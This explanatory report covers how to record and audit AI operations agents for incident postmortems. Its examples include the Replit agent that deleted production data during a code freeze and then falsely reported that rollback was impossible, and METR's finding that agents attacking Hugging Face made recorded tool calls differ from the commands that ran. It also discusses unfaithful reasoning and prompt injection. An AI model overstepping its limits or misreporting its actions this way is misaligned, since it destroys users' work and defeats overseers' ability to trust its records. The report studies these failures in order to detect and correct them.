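Software other than the agent should measure the state of the system before and after each change. One measurement immediately afterwards isn't enough, because a service may recover briefly and fail again, or recover later as a result of somebody else's repair.

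The record of a stop command must include when someone sent it, when it took effect and any action the agent completed in between. According to AWS's *Document history*, users of its DevOps Agent can send messages to a running investigation, which attributes each message to its sender, but the agent picks up messages only between reasoning steps. An engineer who types "stop" may therefore have to wait for the current step to end.

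### A complete record for the queue incident

The record below covers the version of the incident in which the agent proposed the restart and the engineer approved it. The incident and the added details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Incident 118, change 1: restart of the queue workers |
| Actor | The shop's operations agent, run 7, under its own identity |
| Source of the task | The "queue stalled" alert policy, which the agent's owner approved on 3 March. No person started this run. |
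| Permitted autonomy | L2. A human must approve every change. |
| Versions | Model version and settings as the vendor reported them, system prompt 41, tool set 12. Full text of the prompt and tool descriptions attached. |
| Trigger | Queue-length alert at 14:04:05 |
| Information received | 14:04:20: 9,200 jobs waiting. 14:04:35: 80 workers running, all idle. 14:04:50: write-ups of five earlier stalls, three of them deadlocks, attached as retrieved. |
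| Information not received | The database's login records. The agent's role did not include them, and the agent did not ask for them. |
| Agent's written reasoning | "Workers are deadlocked. A restart will clear the stall." |
| Proposal | 14:06:00: restart all workers |
| What the approver saw | "Restart workers to clear deadlock", a graph of the queue, and buttons to approve or reject. The screen did not mention unfinished jobs or the missing login records. |
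| Approval | 14:06:40, by the on-call engineer, from her own phone. The screen had been open for 35 seconds. |
| State before | 14:06:41: 80 workers holding 4,000 unfinished jobs in memory. The restart tool made this count and showed it to nobody. |
| Tool call and result | 14:06:42: restart of all workers, matching the approved proposal. All 80 had restarted by 14:06:58. |
| State after | 14:07: the 4,000 jobs are no longer in memory. 14:12: no job has finished and the queue is still growing. |
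| Who could stop it | The engineer, until she approved. Nobody could cancel a restart once it had begun. |
| Stop commands | 14:13:00: the engineer paused the agent. The pause took effect at 14:13:02. The agent made no changes after the restart. |
| End of the stall | 14:31: a database engineer renewed the expired credential. |
| Integrity | The tool gateway wrote this record, and the agent cannot edit it. The restart also appears in the workers' own log. |

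This shows that the engineer had little chance of knowing about the jobs. It also suggests a simple fix, which is for the restart tool to count the jobs earlier and show the number on the approval screen. The tool already counted the 4,000 jobs one second before it destroyed them.

Reviewers still have to interview the engineer, because the record doesn't include what she expected to happen to the unfinished jobs, whether earlier restarts had gone well, or what else she was doing during those 35 seconds. They shouldn't treat the 35 seconds as evidence of carelessness, since the screen showed only one line of text and a graph.

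### Formats and products now in use

A team building such a record can take some field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data and has conventions for generative AI. These conventions organise a trace into spans, each recording one operation and its duration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent. Software can place the spans for tool calls inside the span for the agent's run, so a reviewer can follow the order of events.

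The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), Wang explains that the project moved them to their own repository in June. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what earlier versions added, including details of tool calls in version 1.38 and a span for retrieving documents in version 1.40. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. An engineer who searches only for the new name will miss older traces, so each trace should include the version of the conventions it follows.

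Greptime's list has no fields for what an approver saw or for stop commands, so a team would have to add them. The conventions also make recording message text and tool-call arguments optional, because these may contain sensitive data. After an incident, a team that accepted the defaults might know how long every tool call took but not what the agent asked for.

According to AWS's product documentation, the journal in its DevOps Agent logs every reasoning step and action, along with all chat messages from the investigation page, and the agent cannot alter an entry afterwards. AWS presents this as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A misled agent might otherwise erase the evidence. CloudTrail separately records calls to the agent's own interface. A customer can check AWS's claims about completeness by making a few known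 changes in a test account and looking for each one in both records.

Google stores every AI Operator trace in Spanner, one of its databases. The gateway, a separate program that carries out AI Operator's changes, also keeps a trace, so reviewers can compare what the agent requested with what the gateway did.

### What investigators could rebuild after the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from such records, and where they get stuck. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how AI agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability rather than using them for operations, but the investigators needed much the same evidence as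 a postmortem team.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange and about 700 had joined the attack. In nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent's assignment traced back to a single coordinating agent. The messages and reasoning also suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge their tests, a motive that server logs would not have shown.

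The investigators also measured how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had well over 95% of the relevant agents' message-board activity in principle, but only a bit over 90% in practice, because many transcripts were missing small parts. An operations team could run the same test by picking 100 changes from its production audit log and looking for each in the agent traces.

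Other facts were harder to recover:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made some recorded tool calls differ from the commands that actually ran. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect.
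- OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or replay its decisions.
- The agents chose their own names. For a while METR took one of them, "PHASEONE", for a stage of a project.

The second problem is a good reason to compare an agent's trace with a log from the system it acted on, as in the sample record.

The selection of transcripts was also a problem. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its report. A team that saves only the traces of runs that caused damage would have no record of the agents that saw the same evidence and did nothing harmful.

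The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of them. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that these reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning METR could publish and could redact non-public information. METR states that the redactions did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

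After the attack, but shortly before its own investigation began, METR proposed wider questions for such studies. According to The Decoder's summary, these include which safeguards were active and whether the misbehaviour began in training. METR did not examine either in this case. A company that uses a vendor's model can record which of its own safeguards were active, but it would need the vendor to investigate the training.

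The most useful evidence for linking the agents to the attack was ordinary identifiers, which OpenAI and Hugging Face could match without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's technical report recounts that, while investigating suspicious activity on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Both companies also found the same server name and the same outside account in their records.

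### What a full record costs

Storage costs depend on how a team saves the text. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls to its model during an investigation and collects 50 kilobytes of new text before each call. If the software stores each item once, the trace takes up 10 megabytes. But the model may receive all the earlier text again at every call. If the software saves the whole input each time, it stores the first item 200 times, the second 199 times, and so on:

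200 + 199 + … + 1 = (200 × 201) / 2 = 20,100 copies, or about 1 gigabyte.

The shop can avoid storing duplicates by keeping one copy of each item and an ordered list of the items in every input. Reading a trace can cost far more than storing it. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in AI credits, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript, though most operations traces should be much shorter.

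Traces also collect secrets. If an agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, the password ends up in the trace, where more people and perhaps other agents can find it. The same can happen with customer names and addresses. AWS warns that its DevOps Agent does not filter personal information from its summaries, and recommends keeping such data out of the logs the agent reads.

Removing a secret completely can also remove evidence, as the credentials in the Hugging Face case show. Software can instead replace a long random credential with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from it. Two entries with the same fingerprint almost certainly refer to the same credential, but nobody can feasibly recover the credential from the fingerprint. This is less safe for phone numbers, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. The team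 should either include a secret key in the calculation for phone numbers or delete them.

A team can reduce the risk further by deleting most full traces after a few weeks and keeping only a short summary of each. It should limit who can open the full traces, and suspend deletion as soon as someone declares an incident. It also has to keep full traces long enough that they still exist when people notice a slow failure.

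A replay from a complete record may still give a different answer, because small differences in how a vendor's computers process a request can change the output even when the model's randomness is off. The trace therefore has to contain the original output. A replay should also use the saved tool results, because an agent that contacts production again may find that the system has changed, or may repeat the damage. The Diagrid executive recommends saving an agent's progress at each step so that it can resume after a failure. Reviewers could use the same saved steps to replay only the decision they want to examine.

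The downside for engineers is harder to measure. A full trace includes the basic questions they asked the agent, the suggestions they rejected and how long they took to approve a change. If managers use it to rank engineers, Allspaw's argument about punishment applies, and engineers will have a reason to consult a private chatbot instead. The company would then lose the information that Reed wants responders to give the incident commander. No study described here measures this effect in software teams, but the aviation evidence on confidentiality makes it plausible.

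Companies can reduce the fear by telling engineers what the software records, letting them read and comment on their own entries, and keeping traces out of performance reviews. Engineers will find it more convincing that traces stay out of performance reviews if managers outside the incident review cannot open them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. People must be able to use these logs to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works. The provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The article does not list the fields a log must contain for most high-risk systems, but it sets a minimum list for systems that identify people remotely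 from their faces or other biometric data, which includes the identity of the people who verified the result.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Telukunta and colleagues still give the August 2026 date for the Act's rule on human oversight.

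The shop's operations agent would almost certainly not be high-risk. The answer is less clear for an agent at a large cloud provider, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure. But the Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property, such as the fire-alarm controls of a cloud computing centre. An agent that restarts software would probably not fit that description.

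The Act's high-risk list also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the shop fed its approval records into an AI system that scored its engineers, that system could be high-risk even though the operations agent was not.

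## Whether an agent's own account can be trusted as evidence

The sample record of the queue incident includes two sentences that the agent wrote before it proposed the restart: "Workers are deadlocked. A restart will clear the stall." Reviewers can be sure that the agent wrote them, but not that a belief in a deadlock led to the proposal, because a language model can state one reason while something else in its input determines what it does.

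Agents produce three kinds of account, which differ in the information the model had when it wrote them. Reasoning text comes before the action, so the outcome cannot have influenced it. An explanation requested afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's written confession, may draw on everything in the record by then, including the damage and the tone of the question. A postmortem that an agent drafts also draws on other people's messages, and readers can easily mistake it for a whole team's finding.

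### Reasoning written before the action

Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it accurately represents the process that led to the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways the text can be unfaithful. It may include something that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did. Either could lead the shop's engineers to repair the wrong thing.

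In one common test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, that study tested only one kind of hint, somebody's opinion about the answer, on one set of exam questions.

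Even if an agent usually mentions what influenced it, its silence is weak evidence. Suppose the shop's reviewers think it equally likely that the write-ups of earlier deadlocks did or did not drive the agent's diagnosis. Suppose also that the agent mentions the write-ups 75% of the time when they drive its diagnosis, and never otherwise. If its reasoning text doesn't mention them, the probability that they drove the diagnosis is

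(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2.

The silence lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, which is still too high to dismiss. The 75% rate is invented, and the true rate for an agent in an outage could be quite different.

Other tests change or remove the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four that Lanham and colleagues developed: asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer with filler in place of its reasoning, it probably did not need the reasoning.

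*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar idea to single reasoning steps in 16 leading models, testing whether the answer depends on each step. The models judged the sentiment of short texts and solved school-level maths problems. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the steps were necessary on the maths problems. But a capable model hardly needs to reason to judge the sentiment of a short text, so these figures may understate how much it relies on its reasoning in a difficult outage.

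Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered without altering the text. They cut off a model's reasoning on a maths problem just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times. They did the same just after the step. They call the difference in how often the model reached its original answer the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same answer, starting after the step) − P(same answer, starting before it)

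In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error. The first suggestion made no difference, but the second led it to a misplaced point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to identify the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one.

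This is mildly encouraging for postmortems, which mostly concern wrong answers. Du and colleagues also found that models had rarely settled on their wrong answer before they began to reason. The one model they tested in its reasoning mode had done so in 12.4% of its wrong responses, and it approached the mistake gradually in most of the rest. A reviewer therefore has some chance of finding where an agent went wrong. But these were small models solving problems with one correct answer, and the results may not carry over to a much larger agent diagnosing an outage.

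Companies that develop models have published evidence both for and against trusting a model's stated reasoning. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. They also cite Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Du and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that readable reasoning will reveal how the model works. Du did their study as an intern at Cohere, another developer. Some vendors also give customers only a summary of the reasoning text, which can leave out more.

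Reviewers can still use the agent's account to form hypotheses and test them with replays. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, changes the factor the model called decisive. For example, if the shop's agent cited the idle workers, engineers can replay the incident with busy ones.

### Asking an agent why it did something

When an engineer types "Why did you do that?", the software sends the model the conversation so far, with the question at the end. The model then writes a likely continuation, which doesn't require it to retrieve a memory of its motive. If its earlier reasoning and tool results are still in the conversation, it can use them, much as a colleague reading the log could. If the software has dropped them to save space, the model will probably write an explanation anyway.

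The blogger aphyr, in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, goes further and claims that language models have "no special metacognitive capacity" and make up stories about themselves, some of which happen to be right. That may not be true of every model, but a reviewer who has only the explanation can't tell whether it came from self-knowledge or a guess.

The agent's answer may also change from one attempt to the next. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model can describe its own capabilities differently each time, even when the prompt is identical. A team could ask the same question in ten fresh copies of the session. If the agent gives four different motives, at least some of them are wrong or incomplete. Getting the same motive every time would show only that it is the explanation the model is most likely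 to give.

An agent's explanation can save reviewers time when it directs them to something they can check. An agent that still has its trace may find the relevant command among thousands of entries in a few seconds. Reviewers can then use the command itself as evidence and no longer need the explanation.

### The Replit confession

The Replit coding agent that deleted Lemkin's records in July 2025 confessed to him and also gave him a false report of the damage. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing should have changed. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

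Replit's engineers could check the agent's account of the commands and the empty queries against logs. No log could confirm its claim that it panicked, an excuse a person might give in such an apology. Its claim about "months of work" is also doubtful. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post of 12 July, about a week before the deletion, in which Lemkin described using Replit for the first time, although he may have spent longer collecting the records.

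Lemkin's questions also shaped what the agent wrote. He had it rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke reports that Lemkin also asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff, and calls forcing a model to admit a mistake "a really bad idea". A language model told to apologise will express remorse along with any facts it gives, and the remorse is not evidence.

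The false report could have done more harm. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Somebody could test the claim about the rollback within minutes, unlike a claim about the agent's motive. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering "any database changes and AI conversation context", which contradicts what the agent told Lemkin. The description also suggests that a rollback may remove the conversation in which the agent acted, so a team should save a copy before rolling back.

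Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. None of these changes required knowing why the agent had deleted the data.

People can add false connections to a story too. In Huang's retelling, the agent invented 4,000 users to cover up the deletion. The Register reports that Lemkin had complained before the deletion that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data. It lists the database of 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors and doesn't connect it with the deletion. Huang's version is a clearer story, but the public evidence is mostly Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which may not settle the order of events.

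### Errors that turned into plausible stories

An agent can also give a false account when no one has asked it for an explanation. Wu's study of the personal assistant covers eight weeks of production incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. These silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu calls the most worrying kind "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a fluent, believable but false statement.

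The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" began when a malformed character in a web page cut short a request to the language model. A logging function then wrote the resulting error to the channel that carried data. Wu's team fixed this by sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, the owner asked about software architecture 36 minutes after an automatic alert had entered the owner's chat history. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert, and told the owner to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk. Weeks later, a separate investigation found that missing disk access had caused a fault elsewhere in the system, but the model had no evidence of this when it gave the advice. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether an agent had grounds for a statement, as well as whether the statement was true.

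Ordinary software also produced false records. When a weekly job's call to its model failed, a simple script generated text that looked like a review and recorded that the model had written it. In the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as a normal result. Someone who checks an agent's account against logs like these could confirm a mistake.

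Wu selected only incidents that had a silent phase, so the study can't tell us how often agents turn errors into stories.

### Letting an agent draft the postmortem

Writing a postmortem takes hours, many of them spent copying times out of chat threads. An agent can do this in minutes and is less likely than a bored person to skip a message. Krafton's coding agents already draft its postmortems, and the monitoring company Datadog offers drafting as a product feature.

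*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference, gives a frank account of using Claude to keep Anthropic's own service running. The speaker, Palcuie, is an engineer at Anthropic, which sells Claude. He gives the model the incident's chat channel, the meeting transcript and a template based largely on the one in Google's SRE book.

Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, he asked it to look into a rise in server errors. It found about 200 accounts sending requests with exactly 22 images each. It then found that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts, most of which had not yet sent anything, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug report.

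Claude repeatedly gets one type of outage wrong. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every word Claude generates. If they lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers, when the real problem is the lost cache. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He could put the correction in Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude would then misdiagnose other incidents.

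A postmortem with the same mistake would look reasonable. It would show the rise in requests and recommend buying capacity, but the cache would remain as fragile as before. Palcuie says a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation.

Palcuie finds Claude's postmortems readable but weak on causes. Claude settles quickly on one cause and lacks historical context, such as why nobody ever tested a backup database. He asks colleagues not to share a draft until someone has reviewed it, because he has seen unchecked documents spread through a company and cause "a loss of truth". His team also tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until people have resolved every one. This helps only when Claude recognises its uncertainty, and it showed none about the capacity problem.

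Hochstein (2026), in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, accepts using a model to collect material for an incident report but objects to letting it write the report, because people discover what they don't understand when they have to explain it in their own words. A model might invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and a reader who doesn't know the details would accept the account. He considers AI-written postmortems more dangerous than AI-written code or an AI diagnosis during an outage, because engineers can test code and will see that an outage continues after a wrong diagnosis, but they may never find out that a postmortem is wrong.

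Reed argues that an analyst looks for what nobody saw, whereas a model summarises the information it has. He says one incident happened because someone had come back from vacation, and he doubts an AI would ever find that out. The person's return might not appear in any log, and nothing would prompt a model to check for it. Reed also thinks summaries emphasise whatever came up most often, which may not be what mattered. If a company only intends to have AI summarise its incidents and file the results, he would rather it stopped writing reviews.

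That last piece of advice goes too far for minor incidents. Reed concedes that rushed engineers already write poor summaries and that AI can write better ones. For a five-minute fault that nobody would otherwise have reviewed, an accurate timeline is better than nothing, as long as readers know that nobody has analysed the causes.

Unreviewed drafts also become evidence for the next agent. The agent in the queue incident had read five write-ups of earlier stalls, three of which described deadlocks. If an agent had drafted those three and misdiagnosed the stalls, the agent in the queue incident would have taken those errors as evidence. People rely on such documents too. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* points out that summaries of security incidents have business and legal consequences and help train other analysts.

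### Whether an agent should review itself

When an agent reviews its own work, it may repeat its original error, which is a more immediate worry than the self-interest that is usually the concern with people. If the shop's agent drafts the postmortem and still can't read the database's login records, it will probably blame a deadlock again. A different model with the same evidence might well do the same.

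Wu's experience suggests that a separate AI reviewer needs checking as well. A daily program that used a language model to criticise the assistant's output found real faults, including a fabrication. It also wrongly reported that some text had been cut short, because it had read only a sample of it. The AI collaborator that helped run the system was quick to match symptoms to plausible repairs. In one case, the team tried five fixes in a row for a problem that needed only one file copied. Wu's rules therefore require a complete chain of causes before anyone attempts a fix.

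An agent can reasonably assemble the timeline of its own actions, linking each entry to the underlying log. Reviewers should treat that timeline as a participant's statement. A person who did not approve the agent's actions should write the contributing factors and decide on the repairs. The agent's draft should stay attached to the postmortem so that others can see what the reviewer changed.

### What people remember

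Human testimony is also a reconstruction. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. An engineer who explains an approval a week later may also sincerely give the wrong reason.

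Engineers may also remember the agent differently over time. Reed describes how, during an emergency, automation can seem to have a will of its own and to be impossible to stop or redirect. In the review afterward, the same people see a machine that followed its program. An engineer who said during the outage that the agent was fighting her might say a week later that it did what its settings allowed.

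The main reason to interview the engineer at length and give little weight to the agent's explanation is that she has information nobody wrote down, such as who had phoned her and whether her manager had complained about slow responses. An agent explaining itself afterwards mostly reinterprets a record that the reviewers already have. The engineer's explanation of her own motives may be no more reliable than the agent's, but she can supply new facts.

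Reviewers can use her interview and the logs to correct each other. Suppose she says she had watched several earlier restarts go well, and that she was talking to customer support during the 35 seconds the approval screen was open. The reviewers can check the earlier restarts in the logs. If she also remembers seeing a warning about unfinished jobs, but the saved copy of the screen doesn't show one, she has probably added something she learned later. An interviewer should hear her account before showing her the logs, because afterwards neither she nor the interviewer can separate what she remembered from what she read.

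### Checking an account against other records

A team can check an agent's account in the following order:

1. Save the agent trace and the logs of the systems it touched before anyone rolls back the system or questions the agent.
2. Question the agent in a copy of the session, with neutral wording. Record when it answered and what material it had.
3. Divide the account into single claims about what the agent did, what state the system was in, and why the agent acted.
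4. Check claims about actions and states against records that the agent could not edit, such as the database's own log.
5. Look for a tool result that gave the agent grounds for each claim before it made it.
6. Make sure that the monitoring worked. If a search returns nothing, search the same log for an event that certainly happened.
7. Test claims about reasons by replaying the incident with the supposed reason removed.
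8. Read the independent logs for changes that the account leaves out.
9. Interview the people involved, and mark as unresolved whatever remains uncertain.

Suppose the shop's agent drafts this summary of the queue incident: "The database was healthy. With the engineer's approval, the agent restarted all 80 workers at 14:06 because earlier stalls had been deadlocks. The engineer agreed with this diagnosis. The restart relieved the queue, and service returned at 14:31 with no loss of data." The reviewers would find the following:

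| Claim | Where to check it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The database was healthy. | The agent's permissions and the database's login records | The agent had no grounds for this. The database had been refusing the workers' logins since 14:00. |
| The agent restarted 80 workers with approval. | The tool gateway's record and the workers' own log | Correct. She approved at 14:06:40, and the restart began two seconds later. |
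| Earlier deadlocks were the reason. | Replays with and without the old write-ups | Unresolved until someone runs them. |
| The engineer agreed with the diagnosis. | An interview | Unresolved. The log shows only that she approved the restart. |
| The restart relieved the queue. | Measurements of finished jobs | False. No job finished between the restart and 14:31. |
| The shop lost no data. | The restart tool's count of unfinished jobs | False. The restart erased 4,000 jobs. |

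The draft gives the correct recovery time, so a hurried reader might well credit the restart. The reviewers would learn at step 8 that service recovered because a database engineer renewed the expired credential at 14:31, which the agent's account never mentions.
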